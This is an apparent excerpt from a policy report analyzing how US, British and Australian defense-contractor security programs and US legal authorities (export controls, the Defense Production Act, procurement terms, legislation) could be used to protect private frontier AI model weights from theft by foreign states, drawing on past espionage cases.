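That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, legal charges can understate how secret the material was. In 1985 Chung offered a Chinese official information about the shuttle and acknowledged in the same correspondence that such information was classified as secret. Su and the hackers also stole material on a weapons program identified in the court papers only as "Project A". In their report on it, they boasted of the "highest-level classification" they had seen in any US military material. They had reason to impress their sponsors, but prosecutors relied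 on the report as evidence.

The public record probably leaves out some of the worst classified losses. Prosecutors can avoid discussing classified programs in open court by charging theft of trade secrets, and the government may prefer not to reveal that it has lost a secret at all. Some cases involving classified material do reach trial. A jury convicted Noshir Gowadia, for example, of exporting technical data on the B-2 stealth bomber and other classified projects to China. But the published cases can't show what share of stolen material was classified.

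### What companies report about foreign targeting

DCSA also collects evidence that does not depend on a prosecution. Each year it analyzes contractors' reports of suspicious contacts in *Targeting U.S. Technologies*. The 2025 edition, released on January 28, 2026, found a significant shift toward methods that rely on people rather than purely technical attacks (DCSA, 2026). Foreign intelligence services were exploiting routine business such as hiring and consultations with experts, and the most common method was submitting a résumé.

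The finding is useful to a company that wants to train its recruiters, and it fits Anthropic's warning to investors about job applicants with false identities. It is much weaker evidence about which methods are used to steal the most. Some of the applicants may have only wanted a job. Recruiters can also spot a suspicious résumé, while skilled intruders try to avoid detection. Boeing likewise could not have reported Chung's collection before it knew about it, so one of the industry's best-documented thefts would have gone uncounted for decades.

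Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. If reports about one technology doubled, foreign interest might have doubled, or DCSA might have asked companies to watch for it. The reports count approaches, not losses, and come only from cleared contractors. An AI developer without a clearance would have no duty under the program to tell DCSA about suspicious applications it received.

Figures on security violations have a different weakness. Nearly 60 percent of the violations recorded in fiscal 2025 were data spills, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*, and many spills are probably accidents. A company that reports every misdirected email may look worse than one that never notices its mistakes, and investigators can't tell from either company's count whether espionage has occurred.

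### Whether the failures count against the program

A supporter can fairly object that a list of disasters is a poor way to judge a security system. Nobody knows how many people decided against spying because they expected the vetting to expose them, or how many foreign services chose an easier target. The program covers thousands of facilities, so a handful of prosecutions over several decades would be a very good record if those were the only thefts, but there were surely others, and nobody knows how many.

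There is also no comparison group, because companies outside the program do different work, attract different spies and have no duty to report suspicious contacts to DCSA. A researcher who found more reported espionage at cleared companies could not tell whether the program was failing, was better at noticing theft, or covered companies with more worth stealing.

The Su Bin case comes closest to a comparison between isolated classified networks and ordinary company networks. Military hackers spent more than five years on the conspiracy, and most of what they are known to have taken was unclassified. This is roughly what one would expect if the isolated networks were much harder to reach from abroad. It is only modest evidence that isolation works, because the hackers may have wanted the C-17 files more than anything on a classified network, or the government may have kept other losses secret.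 Isolation did not stop Snowden, who already had access to classified networks as an insider.

These cases offer less support for periodic inspection, and little reason to expect it to expose a spy who already has permission to see the material. Chung came to light because his name was in another suspect's address book, and Snowden because he failed to return from leave and a newspaper published his documents. Chung kept documents under his house, where an inspector checking the locks and classified computers at Boeing would have had no reason to look. Inspections may still prevent thefts by making careless companies fix weaknesses.

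The cases are strong evidence that cleared staff and regular inspections would not by themselves keep a determined state away from a company's technology, but they do not show that a company would be just as safe without vetting.

### Which lessons carry over to model weights

Someone who stole Chung's binders would still have needed engineers, factories and years of testing to build a shuttle. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, argued that China has benefited from stealing blueprints, but that stealing the knowledge needed to turn them into working systems is more helpful. Someone who stole model weights would have less of this work left to do, because the developer would already have done much of it.

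This makes late discovery much more harmful. The arrests of Chung and Williams came after years of theft but still prevented further losses. A developer that caught a thief after the theft of one complete copy of its best model could protect only its later models. Software companies can repair the flaws that Williams's stolen tools exploited if they learn what those flaws are, but the developer would have no similar way to disable a stolen copy of its weights.

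The size of the weights gives defenders one advantage. Su's hackers claimed to have taken 65 gigabytes over a couple of years. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill about 1,000 gigabytes, and stealing it at the same pace would take around 30 years. Hackers could move much faster on a network that didn't restrict outgoing data. A strict limit on how much data can leave, which Nevo recommends, would hinder the theft of a large model far more than the theft of a few blueprints, but it would not stop someone from stealing a training method that fits on one page.

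The insider cases support Nevo's call for limits on what one trusted person can do alone. Mak and Williams had legitimate reasons to work with the material they stole, and the people who train and run a frontier model will have legitimate reasons to work with the model. A developer could adopt the NSA's two-person rule for copying without waiting for the government to clear its staff, and the rule would cover senior managers too.

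A developer's main commercial weights, like the C-17 files on Boeing's network, are on company systems that the program does not cover. Lohn blames most major past intrusions on basic lapses such as default passwords, unencrypted data and missing multifactor authentication. A company can fix these without security clearances, but Boeing's experience suggests that a patient state may get past defenses well beyond the basics.

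Lohn also pointed out that many AI companies have little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage. Holding a model back from the public can make it more tempting to steal. When Lohn testified in April 2026, outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do.

Suppliers matter for the same reason they did in the fighter programs. A developer may place copies of its weights with cloud companies and data center operators, and a thief needs to steal only the least protected one. An F-22 contractor could lose one component's design without exposing the rest of the aircraft, but a theft from a data center that runs the whole model could expose all of it. Such a data center would therefore need defenses as strong as the developer's own.

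## Whether the government can impose these duties on private AI developers

Most of the defenses that might have stopped those thefts cost money and slow a company down, so developers may not adopt them unless someone can require it. The contractor program cannot require it, because the program binds only companies that find a sponsor and sign its security agreement.

### The limits of classification

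Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, limits when the government could classify frontier model weights. An official may classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. The information must also fall within one of the order's listed subjects, and its disclosure must threaten identifiable damage to national security.

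Frontier weights would probably pass the last two tests, since the subjects include scientific and technological matters related to national security, but they fail the first. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, trains its models with its own money and for its own customers. The order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. No agency originated Larkfield's weights, so none controls them in this sense. Officials could, however, classify a model they had paid Larkfield to train.

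The ownership condition comes from an executive order, so a president could remove it without Congress. That would change what officials may classify, but it would not create a duty for Larkfield. Classification mainly binds government staff and people who have signed nondisclosure or security agreements. The Espionage Act also covers outsiders who leak national defense information, but courts have generally required that the government itself had kept the information closely held. Atomic energy law restricts some information that private companies create for themselves, but only information about nuclear matters.

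### Contract conditions

An agency can attach security terms to its purchases, and a company that wants the sale has to accept them. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 uses this power by directing the Defense Department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. The department must then put the framework into its acquisition rules and its cybersecurity certification program. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes the rules as covering contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The department must weigh the costs of its requirements against the benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

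It is unclear whether the framework will protect the developer's original weights or only the department's copy. The statutory text in Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* concerns risks to the department "from the use of such technologies". That wording would cover tampering with the originals, because tampering could corrupt later copies, but probably not theft of the originals.

A contract could state that the developer must protect both. Courts would probably uphold that, since they give the military wide latitude over what it buys. They have been less willing to uphold conditions only loosely connected to a purchase. Appeals courts disagreed about President Biden's attempt to require contractors' employees to get vaccinated against Covid-19, and in 2022 the Eleventh Circuit found that the requirement probably exceeded the president's procurement powers. If the government demanded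 that Larkfield get security clearances for its entire research staff in return for a small software order, courts might object for the same reason, and Larkfield could also turn down the order.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies even to companies that seek nothing from the government. Title I lets the president require a company to accept defense orders and fill them before others. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. But Title I covers buying and allocating goods and services, and it does not mention vetting researchers or limiting foreign owners. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders also let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale.

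Section 705, in Title VII, is more useful because it lets the president demand reports and inspect records and premises, including for studies of the industrial base. President Biden relied on the act in 2023 to order developers of the most powerful models to report who held the models' weights and how those weights were protected. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rule.

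A later president could revive the reports and add questions about foreign owners and lenders. A court might well accept all of this as information about the industrial base. It would be less likely to accept that section 705 lets officials order companies to fix the problems the reports reveal. Title III lets the government pay for production capacity, which might help fund the secure data centers in Nevo's plan. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so they are a weak basis for a permanent regime.

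### Emergency powers and invention secrecy

Once a president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president to block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign person has an interest. A president might use it to stop a foreign government's fund from buying shares in Larkfield, or to end a lease on a foreign data center. It would not allow the president to require clearances for Larkfield's American staff, because their employment involves no foreign property interest.

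The act also exempts many transfers of information. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A developer could argue that model weights are information too, although the exemption excludes some material that export law controls.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 looks closer to what Arnold wants because it can silence a private inventor, but the process starts with a patent application. If a defense agency finds that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep it secret for up to a year. The government can renew the order, and the inventor can claim compensation. Developers protect their weights as trade secrets, so officials would have no application to act on. They could impose secrecy on a training method that Larkfield tried to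 patent, but Larkfield could avoid further orders by not applying for more patents.

### Export controls and the June 12 letter

The government has already used export law to restrict a frontier developer. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards meant to limit its use for hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license to export Fable 5 or its more restricted relative, Mythos 5, to any country, or to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

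Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours of receiving the letter because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

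The government backed down in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Commerce had sent such letters fairly often to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

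Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows the government to require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

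Both grounds could be challenged. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, so it is an odd basis for restricting a user in Canada. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. On June 18 four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and what criteria would apply to other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

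Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, but the directive's withdrawal probably left a judge little to decide. Future challenges would also be difficult because the 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A developer would generally have to show that Commerce had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers.

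A license requirement for the weights themselves would be easier to defend. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce that rule. If Commerce restored the control, Larkfield might need a license to send weights to a foreign data center or to give a foreign director or researcher access to them. Commerce could attach security conditions to each license. It could not use this power to vet Larkfield's American staff or make a passive foreign fund sell its shares, since neither involves an export.

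### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed EO 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which disclaimed any plan to license AI models. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

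Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for those models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models.

Just Security argued that a compulsory version would have been unlawful without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would have stopped it immediately. The leading precedent is the 1952 steel seizure case, in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

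In early August, an official said the Trump administration's AI framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and who had seen it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cited reports that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August how a developer could appeal. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

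Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that all this amounts to licensing, because officials set a secret standard, help decide who gets early access, and in practice influence when the public gets access. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner doubts that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

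That fairly describes the pressure on companies, but a developer that ignored the framework would not violate the order. Officials would need some other legal power to stop the release, and the June 12 letter shows that they might use export law.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

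The framework would do little to bring contractor-style security to developers, because it tests what a model can do, not how well its developer protects it. The order mentions insider risk, but in connection with protecting models that developers share with the government. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

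### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress could impose nearly all the contractor duties by statute, but so far it has mostly asked for guidance. The 2025 intelligence authorization bill included a provision on model weights, insider threats and clearances that called for an "AI Security Playbook" (ClearanceJobs, September 2025). In June 2025, Representative Darin LaHood introduced a separate bill with much the same content, H.R. 3919, which went to the House Intelligence Committee that month (Congress.wiki, 2025).

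H.R. 3919 would have required the NSA to study weaknesses at advanced data centers and AI developers, and to judge whether any level of security would need substantial government involvement, according to Congress Docket's summary, *To direct the Director of the National Security Agency to develop strategies*. The study would also have considered weight protection and insider threats in a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure environment. The bill authorized no regulation or enforcement, so a developer could have ignored the playbook the NSA produced.

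Congress enacted a more limited version when it folded the intelligence bill into the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 6601, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), requires the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. The NSA may work with companies that volunteer. The section does not mention model weights, insider threats or clearances, and the other three AI sections in the act's intelligence division concern the intelligence agencies' own use of AI.

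The next defense authorization bill was unfinished in mid-October 2026, though the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Another bill in Congress, S. 4656, would apply to companies that provide frontier models to the Defense Department under contract, so it would not cover a developer with no military business.

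Other proposals focus more on dangerous models than on stolen ones. The Congressional Research Service lists a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. Conner mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to set rules for restricting models. If Congress adopts security duties, it may well do so in a defense bill, where most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has passed, according to Lawfare.

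### Constitutional objections

A statute would settle whether officials had the power to act, but developers could still challenge it under the Constitution.

**Speech.** The James Madison Institute warned that an administration able to block a model's release could extract concessions from its developer, including over what the model may say. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held, in a challenge to export rules on encryption, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Whether the First Amendment also protects model weights is unsettled.

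A duty to guard weights would be fairly safe from this objection, because a developer that already keeps them secret loses no chance to speak. A ban on publishing weights or training methods, which Arnold's plan would need, would be much more vulnerable. Limits on foreign ownership have the best precedent. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market. But Congress passed that law specifically to deal with foreign adversaries, and a judge might be more skeptical of similar limits on a Japanese or Canadian investor.

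The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about Monsanto's pesticide data, that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets as property. A developer could therefore demand compensation if the government took its weights or disclosed them. Security rules would be harder to challenge on this ground, because they cost money but leave the developer free to use and sell its model, and courts rarely treat such costs as a taking. Larkfield would have a stronger claim if a secrecy order kept it from selling its best model. Even then, the usual remedy is payment, so the objection might make the regime expensive without stopping it.

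The due process objection is strongest against rules like the June 12 letter, which gave Anthropic no published standard to meet. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before the president ordered it to sell. Judge Lin relied on a similar principle when she ruled for Anthropic in August 2026.

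In the 1950s, a defense contractor's engineer lost his clearance and his job because of statements by informants he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. President Eisenhower issued an order on contractor hearings the next year. Congress could give AI researchers and companies the same hearing protections.

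Even with hearings, researchers denied access might get little help from the courts. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have since largely refused to review denials on their merits. That deference makes sense when the government decides whom to trust with its own secrets. But a researcher barred from a private company's model would have a stronger claim to a full review, and Congress could guarantee one by statute.

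### The routes compared

The table ranks the routes by how much of the contractor program the government could impose through each. CFIUS could also set conditions on particular foreign investments, whichever route the government used.

| Rank | Route | Developers it reaches | Duties it could carry | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New legislation | All that Congress chooses to cover | Vetting, inspection, ownership limits and protection of weights | Good, if it includes clear standards and appeals |
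| 2 | Contract conditions | Those that sell to the government | The same duties, by agreement | Good for terms closely tied to the purchase |
| 3 | Export controls | Those with foreign staff, partners or customers | Limits on foreign access to weights, and security conditions on licenses | Plausible for weights, doubtful for remote use |
| 4 | Defense Production Act | All, while the powers remain in force | Reports on security and owners, some inspection, and funding | Fair for reports, poor for detailed security rules |
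| 5 | Emergency economic powers | Those with foreign deals | Blocking particular investors or partners | Uncertain because of the exemption for information |
| 6 | Invention secrecy | Those that apply for patents | Secrecy for one invention | Good, but a developer can avoid it |

A president who did not want to wait for Congress could combine contract terms, export controls on weights and mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act. Larkfield would then have to disclose its foreign owners, and its foreign partners could lose access to its weights. But if Larkfield sold nothing to the government, the president would need a statute to require it to obtain a security clearance for its chief executive, seat government-approved directors or submit its American researchers to federal vetting.

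## How the United Kingdom and Australia clear their contractors

Congress could set security duties for AI developers without copying the American contractor program. The United Kingdom and Australia also let private companies hold government secrets, but they made different choices about which companies may join, what foreign owners must give up and how officials check compliance.

### Facility clearances in the United Kingdom

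A British company needs a facility security clearance to hold government material classified SECRET or above on its own premises. For material from foreign partners, the threshold is CONFIDENTIAL. The older name for this status is "List X". The UK government's *Industrial Security departmental responsibilities* (2018) applied that term to individual sites rather than whole companies, so a large contractor may need several clearances.

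The current rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024). As in the US program, a company needs a sponsor and cannot ask for a clearance itself. The sponsor can be a British government department, a cleared contractor that wants to subcontract secret work, an allied government or an international body such as NATO. A company without a clearance can bid for most secret contracts but must get one before the award. Officials are not allowed to favor bidders that already have a clearance.

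Britain treats a site's clearance status as sensitive, because knowing which sites hold secrets would help an attacker. A company may tell only government staff and other cleared suppliers that it is cleared. An investor examining an AI developer's London office might therefore not be able to find out whether it was cleared.

One board member, the *board-level contact*, is responsible for security and should be senior enough to get problems fixed. The *facility security controller* runs security day to day, which includes writing the company's instructions, training staff and reporting breaches. A *personnel security controller* decides which employees to put forward for government vetting, and the same person may hold both controller posts. Everyone in these roles must be a British national, though dual nationals can qualify. The ministry also requires a cyber security officer but sets no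 nationality condition for that post.

The guidance sets nationality conditions for the security posts and the board. Other employees must have the right level of vetting and a need to know, but there is no general equivalent of the American rule that only citizens can hold a clearance. A French engineer in London might therefore be able to work on a secret British contract, unless the customer restricted the information to British citizens. The company must tell the ministry if it appoints a non-British person to a post that influences who staffs its classified work.

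Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, has a separate screening process for research workers who lack a UK clearance. An AI developer might find this a useful precedent for checking researchers without putting each of them through a full clearance.

### Foreign owners, visits and penalties in Britain

The British test for foreign influence closely resembles the American one, but the usual remedy is much simpler. At least half of the directors must live in the United Kingdom and be British nationals. If exactly half meet this requirement, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may require a British majority if a company works on critical infrastructure or holds a very large amount of classified material.

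Under the British rules, an American AI developer counts as a foreign owner. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, set up a London subsidiary with four directors. It could appoint two Americans if the other two directors were British residents and nationals and one of those two chaired the board. Unlike the American rules for outside directors, the British rule does not require these two to be independent, so a long-serving British employee of Larkfield could probably fill one of their seats. Officials must still find the board as a whole acceptable.

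This burdens the owner less but is probably a weaker safeguard, since a director whose career depends on the parent company may hesitate to oppose it. The ministry also puts security terms in its contracts and repeats its checks whenever the company's ownership or board changes. The company must report, in advance if possible, any foreign purchase that would bring a holding to 5 percent or more. Cleared companies also count as "critical suppliers to government" under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, Britain's investment screening law.

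Officials are supposed to visit sites every two years, or every year for sites that hold TOP SECRET material. A company that neglects its duties can face financial penalties or lose its contract or clearance, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution. If the ministry refuses a clearance, it may be unable to tell the company why.

Public sources do not appear to show how many visits take place on time, but there is more evidence on the vetting of individuals. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in 2023 that UK Security Vetting had missed nearly all its targets since moving from the Ministry of Defence to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office replied that waiting times for the highest clearance had more than halved in the year to April 2023, according to Dunton's *MPs doubt Cabinet Office’s ability to fix security-vetting failings*. In an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Defence*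 page, a minister states that the service meets its targets for every type of clearance, but gives no waiting times.

### The Australian program

An Australian company can apply to join the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP) without a sponsor or a contract. Before April 2019, it needed a contract. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Security Program* (2026) sets out four membership levels, which match the country's classification levels.

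| Level | Highest information the member may handle |
|---|---|
| Entry | OFFICIAL: Sensitive |
| 1 | PROTECTED |
| 2 | SECRET |
| 3 | TOP SECRET |

A company chooses a level in each of four security domains: governance, personnel, physical security, and information and cyber security. The governance level must equal the highest of the other three. A consultancy whose staff read secret files only at a customer's office might need Level 2 for personnel but only Entry Level for its own building.

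A company without a defense contract can join the program, but it should apply at Entry Level and must justify applying for a higher level, for instance with a letter from a contract manager. Entry Level members cannot sponsor their employees for clearances. A developer worried about foreign spies could therefore get training, advice and a review of its defenses at that level, but it could not have the government vet its researchers.

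Membership in Australia's Defence Industry Security Program is compulsory for companies that handle information classified PROTECTED or above, unless they do so only on the Department of Defence's premises and networks. It is also compulsory for companies that supply or store weapons or guard military bases. Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board can also require a company to join as a condition of approving foreign investment in it. CFIUS, the board's US counterpart, has no comparable membership scheme that it can require a company to join.

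Each member names a chief security officer, who must be a director or senior executive, and a security officer to handle daily work. Both must be Australian citizens with clearances, and one person may hold both posts. Australia normally grants clearances only to citizens and waives this requirement only in exceptional circumstances. A member can employ foreign nationals in other jobs but must report hiring them. It must also screen all its workers to a national standard, whether or not they have clearances.

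An applicant declares its foreign directors, shareholders, revenue, investments and agreements. The Australian Department of Defence says it assesses how much control these give foreign interests and passes the result to the officials who manage contracts. The program's public rules contain nothing like the American series of board resolutions, proxy agreements and voting trusts. Officials can therefore fit their response to the case, but a foreign investor cannot tell in advance what they will ask for.

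The cyber rules may interest AI developers most. Even an Entry Level member must meet the second maturity level of a standard called the Essential Eight on the ordinary company systems it uses to correspond with the Australian Department of Defence. That involves 107 controls, according to the department's *Defence Industry Security Program* (2025), a brochure for applicants. They include prompt software updates, multifactor authentication and limits on administrator accounts. But the rule would not cover a developer's model weights if they were kept on a separate system that never exchanged messages with the department.

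### What auditors found in Australia

In 2021, the Australian National Audit Office judged the department's administration of the program only "partially effective". The department had 16,503 active contracts worth A$202.4 billion and did not know which of them required membership. It had completed four in-depth audits of members. Of 1,267 applications, 591 were still pending, including 237 from companies that already had defense contracts.

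An internal review in 2019 found 13 cases in which companies without DISP membership had contracts classified SECRET or above, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Review of the contract administration of the DISP*. In nine cases the contracts were still active, and the companies had been doing the work for between 16 months and five and a half years. The department responded administratively and imposed no penalties.

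It then spent much more on the program. Staff numbers rose from 14 in 2020 to more than 80 in 2021–22, and the budget rose from A$2 million to A$22.6 million. By late 2022 officials were reviewing about 500 members a year and auditing another 20 to 30 in depth. The program had 1,268 members at the time, so the average member would be reviewed every two and a half years and audited in depth less than once every 40 years. These averages don't apply to the riskiest companies, because the department mostly chooses which members to check by priority and known problems.

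The contract data were slower to improve. In December 2024 the Australian Government (2024) reported about 4,000 lower-level contracts that required membership and another 5,000 that might, but it still had no central register of contracts. It planned to pilot a process for handling persistent violations with the first companies in 2025, four years after the audit.

Membership had passed 1,400 by August 2025, when the Australian Department of Defence expected applications to take 90 to 180 days. Growth then contributed to a new backlog. In 2026 the department introduced conditional membership, which lets a company join before it has finished its cyber improvements. This shortens the wait by accepting weaker security for a time. The department has also begun to base cyber requirements on the systems a company uses and the information on them, which could suit an AI developer better than one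 standard for every member.

Australia's Department of Defence can now respond to violations in steps, from informal advice and extra reporting to downgrading, suspending or ending membership. A member can reply in writing before a final decision and later go to the Commonwealth Ombudsman or the courts, according to the department's *Maintaining membership* page. A company refused a clearance in Britain for reasons it cannot see would have much less basis for a challenge.

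When the Australian government let any company apply, it did not first hire enough people to process the applications, and companies with urgent defense work waited in the same queue as newcomers. A US regime that allowed AI developers to volunteer would bring in far fewer companies, but it could still cause delays because DCSA is already far behind on its inspections.

### The three programs compared

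| Point | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Needs a sponsor | Needs a sponsor | Applies itself, but must justify higher levels |
| Foreign owners | Limits chosen from a standard series, up to loss of all control | At least half the board British and resident in the UK, plus contract terms | Declaration and case-by-case assessment |
| Foreign staff | Citizens only, with a narrow exception for rare skills | British nationals in the main security posts; vetting for others | Citizens in the security posts; clearances for others only by waiver |
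| Inspection | Due every 12 or 18 months; about every 2.7 years at the 2025 rate | Due every two years, or every year for TOP SECRET | Yearly self-report, with audits chosen by risk |
| Penalties | Bar on new classified work, then loss of clearance | Financial penalties, loss of contract or clearance, possible prosecution | Steps from advice to loss of membership |

The British program seems to fit AI developers' mixed workforces best, and the Australian one makes it easiest for a company to seek help. Neither country has published evidence that its program stops more spies than the American one does. The Australian audits measured whether officials followed their own rules, not whether the program stopped spies.

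### Working across borders

A company's clearance does not automatically apply abroad. Governments sign agreements to protect each other's classified information, and each then vouches for its own companies and people. The United States has such agreements with both the United Kingdom and Australia. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010) page, updated in December 2026, also lists arrangements for British companies that exchange secrets with Australia and Canada.

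According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* page, the Pentagon could ask the British government to clear a British company's site for secret work. Overseas companies cannot join Australia's program, but they can work on its classified contracts if their country has an agreement with Australia and Australia recognizes the clearance their government granted. Recognition avoids a second full investigation but does not remove a country's own ownership rules, so Larkfield's American parent would still count as a foreign owner in the United Kingdom. The US exemption for certain allied owners likewise removes only one approval.

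Visits follow a similar chain. A British engineer who needs to see classified information at a US site fills in a request, and the company's security officer confirms the engineer's clearance. A British visits office then sends the request to the embassy in Washington, which passes it to the US government. The visits office must receive the request at least 35 working days before the visit. One approval can cover repeated visits to the same site for up to a year.

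The procedure is simpler for less sensitive visits. Company security staff can arrange visits themselves if they last up to 21 days, involve nothing above OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, and are between countries that belong to the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group. The group has 37 members, including Japan and most of NATO. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where American developers have planned data centers, are not members.

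### A developer with staff in London and servers abroad

Suppose Larkfield has 100 researchers in London and rents a data center in Australia. If the British government wanted a secret version of Larkfield's model, the London office could get a British clearance and use vetted local staff, some of whom might not qualify for American clearances. The Pentagon could use that office for secret work too, if it was willing to release the information to Britain. With the support of a senior Australian official, an Australian subsidiary could seek Level 3 membership for a site that ran a model on TOP SECRET files.

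These arrangements would help Larkfield sell to allied governments but would do little to protect its main commercial weights, because the agreements cover only information that a government has classified. If Larkfield copied those weights to the Australian data center, the agreement would not require either government to protect them, even if the operator held clearances. The British guidance notes that companies can also use the program's security controls to protect their own technology, but it does not require them to.

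The procedures are also designed for secrets that are kept in one place and that people travel to see. A researcher in London might work on a training cluster in California every day without leaving the office. The US government would learn from a visit request who was coming and when, but the risk to the weights would depend on what the researcher could open and copy remotely. Larkfield could write one set of access rules for all its offices and put the same terms in its data center contracts, but it could not make an allied government check compliance. A London researcher who did no classified work would have no sponsor for vetting in the UK either.

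Governments could negotiate a new agreement to cover privately owned weights. They would first have to agree on which models it protected, because they could not rely on classification markings to identify them. Each government would also need the legal power to inspect companies that had never sought access to its classified information.
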